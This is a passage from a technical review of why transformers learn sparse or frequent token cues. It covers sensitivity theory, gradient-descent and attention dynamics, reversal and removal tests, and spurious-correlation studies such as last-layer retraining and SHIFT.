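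Softmax attention, a standard part of the transformer, may partly counteract the bias toward low sensitivity. RoBERTa had somewhat lower sensitivity when the researchers replaced the softmax in its attention with a ReLU function, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They suggest that softmax encourages the network to concentrate on a few tokens, which can make it more sensitive to them.

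These comparisons support the claim that transformers are less sensitive than other networks trained on the same data. They don't test whether a transformer learns the less sensitive of two rules that both fit the data. An architecture could have low sensitivity on average and still learn one rule over another for other reasons.

### When noisy inputs reward the simpler rule

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that choice. They labeled strings of bits using a function, then gave each bit some chance of flipping and trained transformers and LSTMs on the resulting strings with the original labels. They then tested the networks on strings without flipped bits to see whether they had learned the original function.

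Transformers did well when the label was the majority value of three or five bits in a longer string. At modest noise levels, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs. Transformers also learned the parity of 4 out of 20 bits more often than LSTMs, though many runs of both architectures failed.

For parity and majority over an odd number of bits, however, the best way to predict the label from a noisy string is to apply the original function to it. This isn't true of most functions. Suppose a function returns 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 0.25. If all three bits are 1 in the noisy string, the chance that they were all 1 originally is only 0.75³, or about 0.42. The best prediction is therefore always 0. This constant function has zero sensitivity, whereas the original function has an average sensitivity of 0.75.

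Peters and colleagues prove that, for random functions of many bits, the best predictor on noisy inputs is also less sensitive on average than the function itself. The function has an average sensitivity of about n/2, while their formula gives about 0.30n for the best predictor at a flip probability of 0.25. In 3,200 experiments with random functions that depend on a few bits, transformers typically failed to recover the original function, even though their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible.

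These failures alone don't show a bias towards low sensitivity, because the simpler function was also more accurate on the noisy data. Any network that minimised its errors would tend to find it. Peters and colleagues therefore constructed a target function for which a much less sensitive alternative was almost exactly as accurate on noisy strings. Neither architecture learned the target. The transformers converged on the alternative, while the LSTMs memorised their training examples.

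The researchers then added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity. Within a narrow range of strengths for this term, the transformers learned the target function. This is better evidence for the theory than the architecture comparisons, since the two candidate functions had nearly the same accuracy and the researchers changed the incentive for sensitivity directly. The reward usually failed for a majority over 4 of 30 bits with heavy noise, where the simpler function was much more accurate than the target. Sensitivity therefore seems able to determine which rule a transformer learns when two fit about equally well, as in settings A and B. The trap, however, used noisy bits instead of tokens and compared only one pair of functions.

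### Average sensitivity can give the wrong ranking

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, argue that the average hides important information. They study the whole *sensitivity profile*, which is the number of strings at each level of sensitivity. Their main theorem concerns transformers with random parameters. With probability 1, once the inputs are long enough, such a transformer has at least

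N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of length N that no single flip affects, where D is the width of the network and L its number of layers.

Any function without enough of these strings occupies zero volume in parameter space, so random initialisation will almost surely miss it. Parity and the first-bit function have none, while majority has exponentially many, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that majority occupies a region of positive volume. The first-bit function is harder than majority in this theory, although its average sensitivity of 1 ranks it as simpler.

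The pattern also isn't just a consequence of how common such functions are. If every Boolean function were equally likely, the chance of having at least one string whose output no single flip changes would be only about 63% on long inputs, compared with 100% for random transformers.

In practice, transformers can learn the first-bit function. When Kövér and colleagues trained them on strings of 100 bits, every model trained on the first-bit function or majority learned it perfectly, while the models trained on parity failed. Kövér and colleagues explain the mismatch with their theorem by noting that it is asymptotic, so it applies only beyond some unspecified length.

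A rough calculation puts the theorem's minimum at about N^26.9 strings for a width of 256 and four layers, both within the range they tested. At a length of 100, which they used in training, this is around 10^54 strings, but only about 10^30 strings of that length exist, so the guarantee can't hold there.

In setting B, a rule that uses one copy of the sparse token resembles the first-bit function, because one position in every training input holds the token that decides the label. Transformers learn that kind of rule easily when no other rule fits, so difficulty in learning the sparse rule is probably not why the network followed the frequent tokens. A better explanation would have to show why it learned the frequent rule when both were available.

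### Zero sensitivity with zero accuracy

In setting A, the sparse rule has a sensitivity of 0, the lowest possible value, yet the network that learned it got every shifted input wrong. This is the main objection to treating low sensitivity as a form of robustness.

Sensitivity measures the effect of changing one token at a time, while the shifted test changes all three copies of the sparse token together. With three copies of e1, replacing any one of them doesn't change the sparse rule's prediction. If e2 replaces two copies, it outnumbers e1 two to one and the rule predicts the wrong label. Replacing the third makes the error larger.

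Random replacements would almost never reveal this weakness. The shifted test changes all three sparse copies to e2 in every input. If a tester instead picked three of the 50 positions at random and filled each with a random type from a vocabulary of 59, the chance of making the same change would be about one in four billion.

Vasudeva and colleagues' evidence for robustness concerns random damage. They prove that if each bit keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise becomes random, the output of a function with maximum sensitivity s changes with probability at most ½(1 − ρ^(s²)). For s = 3 and ρ = 0.99, this bound is about 4%. They also find that ViTs beat CNNs on almost all of the image corruptions they tested, including blur, fog and snow. Neither kind of damage systematically replaces evidence for the right label with evidence for the wrong one.

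The rule that the network followed in setting B also has a sensitivity of 0, yet its accuracy on the shifted test remained high. Sensitivity can help predict which tokens a transformer will follow, but it doesn't distinguish this rule from the one that fails the shifted test completely.

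## Gradient descent and attention as a rival explanation

A linear model that only counts tokens would produce nearly the same pattern of results as the central experiment, because gradient descent gives more weight to evidence concentrated in one token type than to evidence spread over many. Most of the results can therefore be explained without a preference for low sensitivity.

### What a token-counting model learns

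The following calculation is this reference's own, not a published result. It uses a model that has one weight per token type and scores an input by adding up the weights of its tokens. The small transformer computes the same score, up to a constant factor, as long as its attention is uniform. The labels are +1 and −1. The calculation assumes that the two classes are equally common and that every type occurs exactly as often as the sampling rule implies on average. The actual count margin of the frequent tokens, d, equals n_d except where rounding changes it.

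All weights start at zero, so the model gives both labels a probability of 0.5. The first step of gradient descent on logistic loss then moves each weight in proportion to the average of the label times the count of that type. For e1, this average is n_s/2, because half the examples are positive and each of those contains n_s copies. For a positive frequent type, it is d/(2m), because the margin of d is spread over m types. After dropping constant factors, the weights are:

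- n_s for e1 and −n_s for e2
- d/m for each positive frequent type and −d/m for each negative one
- 0 for each irrelevant type

In a positive input, n_s copies of e1 each contribute n_s to the score. The frequent tokens have a net majority of d, and each token in that majority contributes d/m. The two contributions are therefore in the ratio

sparse : frequent = n_s² : d²/m

More training doesn't change this ratio. After the first step, every training input has the same score in favour of its own label, and so the same loss. The next step adds the same average again, so the weights grow but keep their proportions.

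Full training leads to the same ratio of weights as one step. On linearly separable data, logistic regression converges in direction to the max-margin, or minimum-norm, solution, a result that *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds on. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every input a score of at least 1 for the right label. With a weight of ±u on the sparse types and ±v on the frequent ones, the sum to minimise is 2u² + 2mv², and the constraint is n_s·u + d·v ≥ 1. At the minimum, the ratio of u to v is n_s to d/m.

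*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* proves a similar result about the first step for a softmax attention model with trainable embeddings. Each token's embedding moves along the output vector by an amount proportional to the token's signed frequency, plus an error that shrinks as the embeddings get longer. By signed frequency, e1 scores 48 times as high as e3 in setting A, which matches the ratio of the weights n_s and d/m there (3 to 1/16).

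### Why spreading the evidence weakens it

The number of copies of the sparse token affects the score twice. Three copies of e1 in each positive input raise its weight three times as fast as one copy would, and the model then adds that larger weight three times when it scores a new input.

The frequent tokens' margin also counts twice, but each type's weight comes from only its own share of it. If all the positive frequent tokens were one type, they would contribute d². Splitting them into m types divides each weight by m but doesn't change the number of tokens in a new input.

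The minimum-norm solution leads to the same conclusion because a weight on the sparse rule adds only two squared terms to the sum, whereas the majority rule adds 2m. In a film review, for example, the model has to learn only one word to use "Friday", but it needs a separate weight for every adjective to balance praise against complaint.

### Comparison with the six settings

On the shifted test set, the sparse token counts against the right label, so the score is proportional to d²/m − n_s². The linear model should classify every shifted input correctly if this difference is positive and incorrectly if it is negative.

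| Setting (n_s, n_f, n_d, m) | n_s² | d²/m | Linear rule predicts | The transformer relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 1, 6) | 9 | 0.17 | sparse | sparse |
| A: (3, 5, 1, 16) | 9 | 0.0625 | sparse | sparse |
| (3, 7, 1, 28) | 9 | 0.04 | sparse | sparse |
| (1, 7, 7, 10) | 1 | 4.9 | frequent | frequent |
| B: (1, 17, 7, 20) | 1 | 2.45 | frequent | frequent |
| (1, 32, 7, 36) | 1 | 1 | tie | frequent |

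The linear rule matches five of the six results. It also explains why the head weights in setting A matched the sparse template so closely, which low sensitivity does not explain. The rule's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.997 with that template, which agrees with the reported value of close to 1.

The agreement is worse in setting B. The linear rule gives e1 nearly three times the weight of a frequent type, so its similarity with the frequent template is 0.84, but Vasudeva and colleagues again report a value close to 1. If the true value is above about 0.9, the network put less weight on the sparse token than the linear rule implies.

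The last row is a problem for the linear rule. Rounding reduces the margin from 7 to 6, and 6²/36 = 1 is a tie, so the linear model's shifted accuracy should be around 50%, with chance imbalances in the training set deciding its predictions on individual inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues found that the network relied on the frequent tokens, as low sensitivity predicts. This is only one setting, and the tie depends on the code rounding down, as the paper's definition specifies. If it rounded up, the margin would be 8 and the ratio 1 to 1.78, and the linear rule would match all six results.

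### Settings that would separate the explanations

A better test would use settings where the two explanations clearly disagree. The simplest is (1, 17, 3, 20), which differs from setting B only in its margin. Each input would have one sparse token, 10 frequent tokens for the right label and 7 for the wrong one. A single replacement can't overturn a margin of three, so low sensitivity predicts that the network will follow the frequent tokens and score close to 100% on the shifted test set. The linear rule gives a ratio of 1 to 0.45, so it predicts that the network will follow the sparse token and score close to 0%. Vasudeva and colleagues did not run this setting.

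Running a few neighbouring settings would make the test more informative.

| Setting | Sparse : frequent in the linear rule | Linear rule predicts | Low sensitivity predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 17, 1, 20) | 1 : 0.05 | sparse | sparse |
| (1, 17, 3, 20) | 1 : 0.45 | sparse | frequent |
| (1, 17, 5, 20) | 1 : 1.25 | frequent | frequent |
| (1, 17, 7, 60) | 1 : 0.82 | sparse | frequent |
| (3, 17, 7, 20) | 9 : 2.45 | sparse | no prediction, as both rules have zero sensitivity |

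The first three rows vary only the margin. Both explanations predict that the network will switch to the frequent tokens as the margin grows, but low sensitivity predicts the switch between margins of 1 and 3, while the linear rule predicts it between 3 and 5. The fourth row is setting B with three times as many frequent types. The majority in each input stays the same, so a change in the network's behaviour would be hard to explain by sensitivity.

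These predictions assume one-hot tokens. If any two frequent types of the same class had embeddings with a cosine similarity of ρ, the frequent contribution would rise from d²/m to d²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. In (1, 17, 3, 20), a similarity of 0.065 would reverse the linear rule's prediction, so the test needs a network trained from scratch on unrelated tokens. Setting A is much less sensitive to this similarity. Even if the network treated all the frequent types of a class as a single type, three copies of the sparse token would outweigh a majority of one by 9 to 1.

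### How attention and values reinforce each other

So far the calculation has kept attention uniform, but training changed it a great deal in setting A. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive how one step of gradient descent changes a single attention head. For a two-class problem like this one, their result reduces to a simple rule. The attention score of a token changes in proportion to

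g × α × (r − r̄)

where g is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, α is the attention that the token currently receives, r is the token's head weight (with its sign reversed if the label is negative), and r̄ is the attention-weighted average of r over the input. A token gains attention if its value exceeds the current average and loses attention if its value is below it. The comparison with an average comes from the softmax, which lets a token gain attention only at the expense of others.

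The token's value changes as well, by an amount proportional to g × α in the direction of the right label. The two updates form a loop:

1. A token with an above-average value gains attention.
2. The extra attention increases the token's share of the output, so the next update changes its value more.
3. The higher value puts the token further above the average, and it gains attention faster.

The table below shows the first step of this loop for a positive input, assuming that attention is still uniform and the head weights follow the linear rule. The average value is 0.18 in setting A and 0.07 in setting B.

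| Token | Value in A | Value minus average in A | Value in B | Value minus average in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse (e1) | 3 | +2.82 | 1 | +0.93 |
| Frequent, right label | 0.06 | −0.12 | 0.35 | +0.28 |
| Frequent, wrong label | −0.06 | −0.24 | −0.35 | −0.42 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | −0.18 | 0 | −0.07 |

In setting A, even the frequent tokens that point to the right label lose attention, because the sparse token raises the average above their small positive value. Attention therefore adds to the advantage the sparse token already had, which fits the high attention the trained network gave it.

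Setting B is harder to explain this way. The correct frequent tokens gain attention there, but the sparse token, e1, gains more. The difference is larger over the whole training set because a frequent type also appears in inputs with the other label, where it loses attention. On average, the score of e1 initially rises about 15 times as fast as that of a frequent type. The linear rule favours the frequent tokens in B only because there are so many of them, and attention tends to reduce that advantage.

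If the head weights kept their linear values, the network would begin to fail the shifted test in B once each copy of the sparse token received more than 2.45 times as much attention as a frequent token. This requires a difference of only 0.9 between their scores before the softmax. Accuracy remained high, so either the attention ratio never exceeded 2.45 or the sparse token had a lower head weight than the linear rule implies. We can't tell which from the published attention figures, because they are totals, not averages per token.

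In the setting with a tie, even slightly more attention on the sparse token would make the network follow it, but the network followed the frequent tokens. If the margin in that setting really was 6, adding attention to the linear rule makes the rule's prediction worse.

### Two early theories of what attention selects

In 2023, two papers proved which tokens attention comes to favour in simplified one-layer models. Both suggest attention should favour the sparse token, even in settings where the trained network followed the frequent ones.

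Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Scan and Snap*, studied a model that predicts the next token of a sequence. They called a token *distinct* if it occurs with only one possible next token and *common* if it occurs with several. They assumed very long sequences, no information about position, and an output layer that learns much faster than the attention layer. Under these assumptions, they proved that distinct tokens gain attention and that a common token loses attention if it is the only common token. With several common tokens, the result requires further conditions. Among the distinct tokens for a given next token, the one that occurs most often receives increasingly more attention than the rest.

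If the label takes the place of the next token, e1 and e2 are distinct and the irrelevant tokens are common. The frequent tokens of setting B are also common, because each type appears under both labels. In (1, 7, 7, 10), the frequent tokens are distinct because they never appear under the wrong label, but each type occurs only 0.7 times per input of its class, compared with once for the sparse token. The sparse token should therefore gain more attention than any other single type in every setting.

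The theory of Tarzanagh and colleagues reaches the same conclusion in a different way. They gave each token a score, equal to its value multiplied by the label, and trained only the attention parameters. These parameters grow without limit, and under suitable conditions their direction converges to one that separates a selected token in each input from all the others by the widest possible margin. Attention on the selected tokens then approaches 100%. From a suitable starting point, gradient descent can converge to tokens that score higher than their close competitors but don't have the highest scores overall.

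When the values are also trained, they define the best selection as the one that lets the output layer separate the classes by the widest margin. In setting B, with output weights of unit length, attending only to the sparse token gives a margin of 0.71, while spreading attention evenly over the frequent tokens gives 0.065. Once all attention is on one token type, the number of copies and the size of the majority no longer matter, although they decide the outcome in the linear rule.

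Taken to its limit, this theory would predict that the network follows the sparse token in all six settings, which is wrong for three of them. But Tarzanagh and colleagues proved their joint-training result only for *regularisation paths*, the sequence of best solutions as a cap on the size of the weights loosens. They left open whether gradient descent on both parts follows the same path. Their model also uses a single trainable query, whereas in the central experiment every position attends to every other.

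### Attention may start late or stop early

These theories could be consistent with setting B if training never reached the limit they describe. There are several reasons to expect attention to lag behind the output weights.

At the start of training, all values are close to zero, so no token is far above the average and the gradient for attention almost vanishes. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) finds that when only a few tokens carry the signal, the output weights learn part of it after one gradient step, while attention aligns with it only after a second. The linear rule may therefore describe early training well, even for a network that later attends very selectively.

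Attention can also nearly stop changing while it is still spread over several tokens. Tian and colleagues found that the leading token's advantage grows roughly as a power of training time at first and only logarithmically later, so the attention pattern appears frozen. This happens sooner when the output layer learns faster. In a test with two classes that shared ten tokens and had ten distinct tokens each, attention concentrated on the most common distinct tokens when both layers had the same learning rate. When the output layer's learning rate was ten times as high, training converged faster but attention stayed more spread out. A similar freeze in setting B could have left the frequent tokens with enough attention to outweigh the sparse one.

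Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Focus and Dilution* that attention can even reverse direction during training. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial sequences of four token types, the most common of which made up 75% of the tokens. At first, the embeddings and output weights changed while the attention parameters barely moved. Between roughly steps 350 and 550, all tokens attended increasingly to the most common one. Attention from the rarer tokens then partly shifted away from it. The cycle repeated as the network learned to tell the rarer tokens apart. The same model showed similar shifts on Wikipedia text and simple children's stories.

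This means that an early preference for one token isn't necessarily permanent. It doesn't show that attention would reverse in the central experiment, where the task was next-token prediction and the common token attracted attention through its frequency alone, with no label for it to predict.

### When all tokens are equally informative

Other recent work supports the idea that attention ends up on very few tokens. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* trains the embeddings for one step and then trains attention until it converges. It proves that if attention settles on a direction, it selects every token that appears under only one label, assuming each input has exactly one informative token. None of the six settings satisfies that assumption. In experiments on IMDB and Yelp reviews without that restriction, the tokens most strongly associated with either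 label also received the highest attention scores. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) studies a task in which the model must find a matching token and copy what follows. It proves, under explicit assumptions about the data and training, that attention in a minimal model eventually falls entirely on the true match, even with squared loss.

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) addressed the joint training that the 2023 theory left open, using a model reduced to a set of values and a set of attention scores. With logistic loss and equal initial scores, the token that starts with the highest value continues to have the highest value, and its attention approaches 100%, even if spreading attention evenly would fit the data just as well. The guaranteed rate is slow, because the bound on the other tokens' relative attention falls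 only with the logarithm of training time. With squared loss, the concentration is only partial. In simulations, the effect disappeared when softmax was replaced with separate sigmoid functions, which don't require the tokens' weights to add up to a fixed total.

This model leaves out an important feature of the central experiment, where a real attention head must use the same parameters for every input. The model's scores are free parameters for one fixed set of tokens. Varre and colleagues also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models with matched training, one using softmax attention and the other sigmoid. The softmax model concentrated its attention much more, so the effect isn't limited to toy models. Training the small network on settings A and B with sigmoid attention would show how much softmax contributes to the network's choice of tokens.

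Their most relevant experiment removed the difference between sparse and frequent tokens. They divided a vocabulary equally among the classes and built every input from the tokens of a single class, so any one token identified the label. A model that counted each token as one vote for its class would still predict correctly after any single token was replaced, as long as the input had at least three. Yet an adversary allowed to replace only one token easily reversed the predictions of a one-layer, one-head transformer.

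This result counts against the idea that such small networks generally learn rules with low sensitivity. A rule with zero sensitivity fitted the data perfectly, but the network learned one whose prediction could change when a single token was replaced. However, the adversary chose the most damaging replacement, so sensitivity to random replacements could still have been low. The weakness gradually disappeared as Varre and colleagues added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens. The central experiment used one layer with one head, the design in which they found the strongest dependence on one token.

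## What reversing, randomising or removing a token shows

A network can depend heavily on one token and still have learned to use others. The 0% accuracy in setting A shows that the sparse token outweighed the frequent tokens when the two conflicted. A different test is needed to determine whether the network had learned anything about the frequent tokens.

### Three tests and three idealised networks

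Each of the following tests changes the sparse token in the test inputs but keeps the label and the frequent tokens.

- In a *reversal test*, every input contains the sparse token of the wrong class.
- In a *randomisation test*, the sparse token comes from either class with equal probability, whatever the label.
- In a *removal test*, the input contains neither sparse token, and irrelevant tokens fill the empty positions.

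The table gives the accuracy to expect from three idealised networks.

| Network | Reversal | Randomisation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the sparse token | 0% | 50% | about 50% |
| Uses both, with the sparse token dominant | 0% | 50% | up to 100% |
| Frequent tokens dominant | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only removing the sparse token distinguishes the networks in the top two rows. Without it, a network that uses only the sparse token either labels inputs at random or gives them all the same label, while a network that also learned the frequent tokens can still use those.

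Randomising the token adds no information here beyond what reversing it provides. Half of the randomised inputs are ordinary and half are reversed, so the accuracy is the average of the ordinary and reversed accuracies. Randomising is more useful with real data, where researchers can often balance a test set so that a cue occurs equally often with each label.

Vasudeva and colleagues ran only the reversal test. The linear model from the previous section illustrates what they could have missed in setting A.

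| Input in setting A | Contribution of the sparse token | Contribution of the frequent tokens | Score for the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | +9 | +0.06 | 9.06 |
| Reversal | −9 | +0.06 | −8.94 |
| Removal | 0 | +0.06 | 0.06 |

The same model gets every reversed input wrong and every input without a sparse token right. A collapse in accuracy under reversal therefore shows which feature dominates, but the model may still have learned the other feature.

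The published head weights don't show whether the transformer relies on the sparse token either. The linear model's weights match the sparse template about as closely, and that model can classify inputs without it.

A removal score of 0.06 is small enough to be obscured by random variation in the training data. The calculation assumes that every token type occurs exactly as often as the sampling rule implies, but in 1,000 random examples some irrelevant types will occur more often under one label. With balanced labels and a vocabulary of 59 types, a single gradient step would give the irrelevant types accidental weights of around ±0.08. Over the 45 irrelevant tokens in a removal-test input, these would add up to around ±0.5, leaving accuracy at only about 55%. Longer training should shrink the accidental weights relative to the others. High accuracy under removal would therefore be good evidence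 that the network had learned the frequent tokens, but low accuracy would be weaker evidence that it hadn't.

Setting B needs the opposite test, which is to replace all the frequent tokens with irrelevant ones and keep the single sparse token. This would show whether the network there also learned the sparse token.

A reversal test's result also depends on how strongly the tester presents each cue. If the test in setting A swapped only one of the three sparse copies, the linear model would score about 3 and get every input right. Burgert and colleagues raise a similar objection to the experiment that set shape against texture. In its images, the texture of one class covered the whole picture, including the background, which gave texture an advantage in networks that add up local evidence.

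### What removal does to attention

Removing a token also changes how much attention the others receive, because the softmax weights must still add up to one. If the removed tokens received a share r of a position's attention, each remaining token's weight at that position grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r). Suppose the three sparse copies in setting A receive 90% of the attention and the other 47 tokens share the rest equally. Deleting the sparse copies makes each remaining weight 10 times as large, and replacing them with irrelevant tokens makes it 9.4 times as large.

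The frequent tokens can therefore contribute much more in a removal test than they did in training. At a single position, this can't change which label the remaining tokens favour, since all their weights grow by the same factor. It can change the final answer when the network combines several positions that attended by different amounts to the removed token. In a deeper network, the larger output also feeds into later layers.

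The other difficulty is that the edited input may be unlike anything in the training data. Every training input in setting A contains three copies of a sparse token, so nothing in training determines how the network should respond to an input with none.

This can badly distort results for images. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of photographs and found that a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". The predictions changed even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first, apparently because the network was using the black squares as evidence.

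A vision transformer allows a cleaner removal because the tester can drop a patch's token instead of painting over the patch. Jain and colleagues' transformer mostly kept its original predictions even when large parts of the image were removed this way. Training on images with half the patches removed changed the transformer's behaviour little but changed the ResNet's a great deal. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses token dropping to find the patches that most affect a prediction. It reports that the training method strongly affects how much a model relies on the object itself, and that some ImageNet classes lead several models to rely on something else in the picture.

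Removing tokens is harder in the central experiment because the prediction head has separate weights for each of the 50 positions and can't take a shorter input. The natural alternative is to replace them with irrelevant tokens, which are common in the training data.

Unfamiliar placeholders can also skew a transformer's answers. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, then changed its answer to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. They reduced this kind of skew in several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, by fitting a linear correction to the output scores, without changing the models themselves.

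Their result suggests that experimenters who remove the sparse token should check the network's scores, as well as its accuracy, before concluding that it learned nothing about the frequent tokens. For example, if removal lowered every score in setting A by 0.1, positive inputs would score −0.04 and negative ones −0.16. The network would label everything negative and get 50% accuracy. But the frequent tokens would still separate the two classes perfectly, and moving the threshold from 0 to −0.1 would restore accuracy to 100%.

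### Features that networks learn but do not use

Networks often learn features that their predictions hardly reflect. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made an influential case for this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures whose background, land or water, usually matches the type of bird. They trained a ResNet-50 to identify the bird and measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background. The worst group is usually birds on the "wrong" background, so this measure works much like a reversal test. They also replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, which is a removal test.

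| Training images in which the background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy, original backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background did very badly on such pictures, but recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained on balanced data. The network's class scores were close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background separately, which is also how the linear model adds up its evidence.

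However, the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have learned about birds before it saw any of these pictures. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder picture in its bottom half, and each half predicted the label perfectly. Worst-group accuracy was 0%, as in setting A.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the network's internal features, using images in which the two halves were independent. Blanking the top half wouldn't have been a clean removal test, because a blank looks more like a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0. The new classifier could identify the bottom half accurately when it showed a digit or a piece of clothing. The bottom half was much harder to identify when it showed a car or truck and the top half had always matched the label in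 the network's original training.

This kind of decoding shows that the network contains the information, but not that training put it there. An untrained copy of the small transformer might pass the same test, since even random value vectors can preserve enough about the token counts for a new head to compare them. Decoding in setting A would therefore need an untrained network as a baseline.

Retraining the last layer this way also works for transformers, though the gains are smaller. With BERT, it raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another and negation words are the misleading cue. On CivilComments, where the model labels online comments as toxic or not, it raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1%.

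Later work has qualified these results. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that retrained models remained susceptible to the misleading cues. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, studied why the method helps, using ResNet-50 and BERT. They found no improvement over ordinary training when the retraining data had the same imbalance as the original training set. The gain came mainly from better-balanced data, from which the last layer learns which available features to use.

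*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear classifier tends to favour the directions in which a network's features vary most. *Whitening* rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points without balanced data or any information about the backgrounds, so the ordinary classifier had been underusing features that were already there. Whitening made no significant difference for BERT on MultiNLI.

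The most direct evidence from a transformer comes from removing a feature inside the network. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers broke the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A person picked out the features that concerned gender, and the researchers set those to zero, a method they call SHIFT.

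| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Worst-group accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Gender features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Gender features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

These figures come from a balanced test set, in which gender doesn't predict profession. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) points out that a classifier trained on biased data can't average more than 75% across its profession and gender accuracies on such a set, because gender and profession conflict in half the examples, where each prediction can match only one of them. The original classifier averages 74.7%, close to that limit. With equal group sizes, its two accuracies imply that it got the profession right 99.3% of the time when gender and profession agreed, but only 24.5%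 when they conflicted.

Removing the gender features raised accuracy for profession by 26.6 points before any retraining. The classifier must therefore already have given weight to profession, though gender usually outweighed it. The linear model predicts the same pattern for setting A. The parallel is limited because Pythia had already learned about gender and professions from general text, while the network in the central experiment started from random parameters.

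The result also holds for other language models. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) found the features to remove with a method based on linear regression that needs less computation. On three language models, their accuracy for profession was comparable to SHIFT's, while accuracy for gender fell to near 50%.

*SAEBench* (2025) automates this procedure as a benchmark that removes the features for one signal and measures how well the classifier then predicts the other. Such benchmarks can't show how often classifiers learn both signals. For example, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* chose only pairs of classes for which the biased classifier reached at least 60% on both.

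### Whether a reversed input has a correct label

The 0% accuracy in setting A is a failure only if the frequent tokens determine the correct label, and nothing in the training data supports this. An input with e2 and a positive majority has zero probability under either label, so Bayes' theorem gives 0/0 for the probability of each label.

The test label depends on which tokens the experimenters reversed. If they had instead chosen a negative label and reversed the frequent tokens, they would have produced the same kind of input with the opposite label, and the same network would have scored 100%.

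In setting A, the sparse token is arguably the better one to rely on. It never appears under the wrong label during training, whereas two of the five frequent tokens in every input indicate the wrong label. Someone who knew only the training data could reasonably follow e2.

In some of the studies with real data, either signal could also serve as the target. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks to identify the background of the Waterbirds pictures, which made the bird the misleading cue, and got similar results. In the biographies, a classifier that is poor at predicting profession is good at predicting gender. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* found that the dominant signal depends on the language model. For some models, the experimenters had to remove profession to improve accuracy for gender.

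The usual reply is that the task determines which feature should count, even if the data doesn't. Marks and colleagues write that "the problem with unintended signals is that they are unintended", however well they predict the label. Someone who asks for a classifier of professions wants it to recognise male nurses, even if the training data contains none. Likewise, the day on which someone wrote a film review doesn't determine whether the review is positive.

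This reply is convincing when there is a task. It also means that the intention has to come from somewhere other than the training labels. In SHIFT, a person supplies it by choosing which features to remove, and in last-layer retraining it comes from the balanced data.

Researchers treat negation words as the misleading cue in MultiNLI, but Holstege and colleagues suggest that a model might need them to work out how two sentences are related. Reversing such a cue could therefore change the correct label.

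The central experiment has no task beyond its sampling rule, so the reply doesn't apply to it directly. Its 0% accuracy is best read as showing only that the network's answer matched the swapped token on every input. Whether this counts as an error depends on which real situation the tokens are meant to represent. Removing the sparse token would largely avoid the dispute, because the frequent tokens would then be the only evidence for either label.

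## How a feature's frequency in the training data affects what is learned

In the central experiment, every training example contains the sparse token of its class. Most cues in real data appear in a smaller share of examples. A critic's catchphrase, for instance, might appear in one review in a hundred. Gradient descent learns such a cue more slowly, and may hardly learn it at all if another feature already predicts the label in the same reviews.

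### The gradient of a feature that few examples contain

Consider a linear model and a feature that has the value 1 in a share p of the training examples, all of them positive, and 0 in the others. Since examples without the feature don't update its weight, gradient descent on the whole training set raises the weight at a rate proportional to

p × r

where r is the *remaining error*, the average probability that the model gives to the wrong label in the examples that contain the feature. It starts at 0.5.

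If nothing else in those examples predicts the label, r depends only on the weight w. For small steps, the weight after a training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate) then satisfies

w + exp(w) = 1 + p × t
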